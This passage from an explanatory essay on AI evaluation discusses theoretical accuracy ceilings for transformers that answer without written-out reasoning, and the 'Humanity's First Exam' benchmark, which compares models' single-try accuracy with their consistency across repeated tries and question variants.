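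On other tasks, a model may reach a high average accuracy even though no amount of training could make it right on every input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies what transformers can do without writing out their reasoning. On some tasks, every such model must fail on certain inputs, but those inputs can be so rare that its average accuracy is still close to 100%. On others, it must fail on a fixed share of long inputs, and on the hardest tasks it can do no better than guess.

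### Easy questions asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Google in November 2026, is a test that grades language models on consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as an original and three variants that change details such as the wording, objects or layout.

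Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and graded them in several ways. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when they needed only one success in several tries at a family of question variants. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

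Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 88.5% of the time. Scattered errors could therefore explain most of the drop from about 97% to 86%, even if no family was especially hard for any model. But the errors were spread unevenly across subjects. Visual perception accounted for 73% of them, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. As with long carries, a user who mostly asks about pictures should expect more errors than the overall score suggests.

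The scores also don't measure the error rate on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but it also means the test includes a far larger share of questions that models get wrong than a random sample would.

The grade for succeeding at least once is close to Harding and Sharadin's idea of a capability that a model may have without always showing it, though they too require reliability under some conditions. The stricter grade is more useful to someone who will ask once and act on the answer. Asking several times and taking the majority answer would remove most occasional mistakes, but not one that the model makes every time it sees the same picture.
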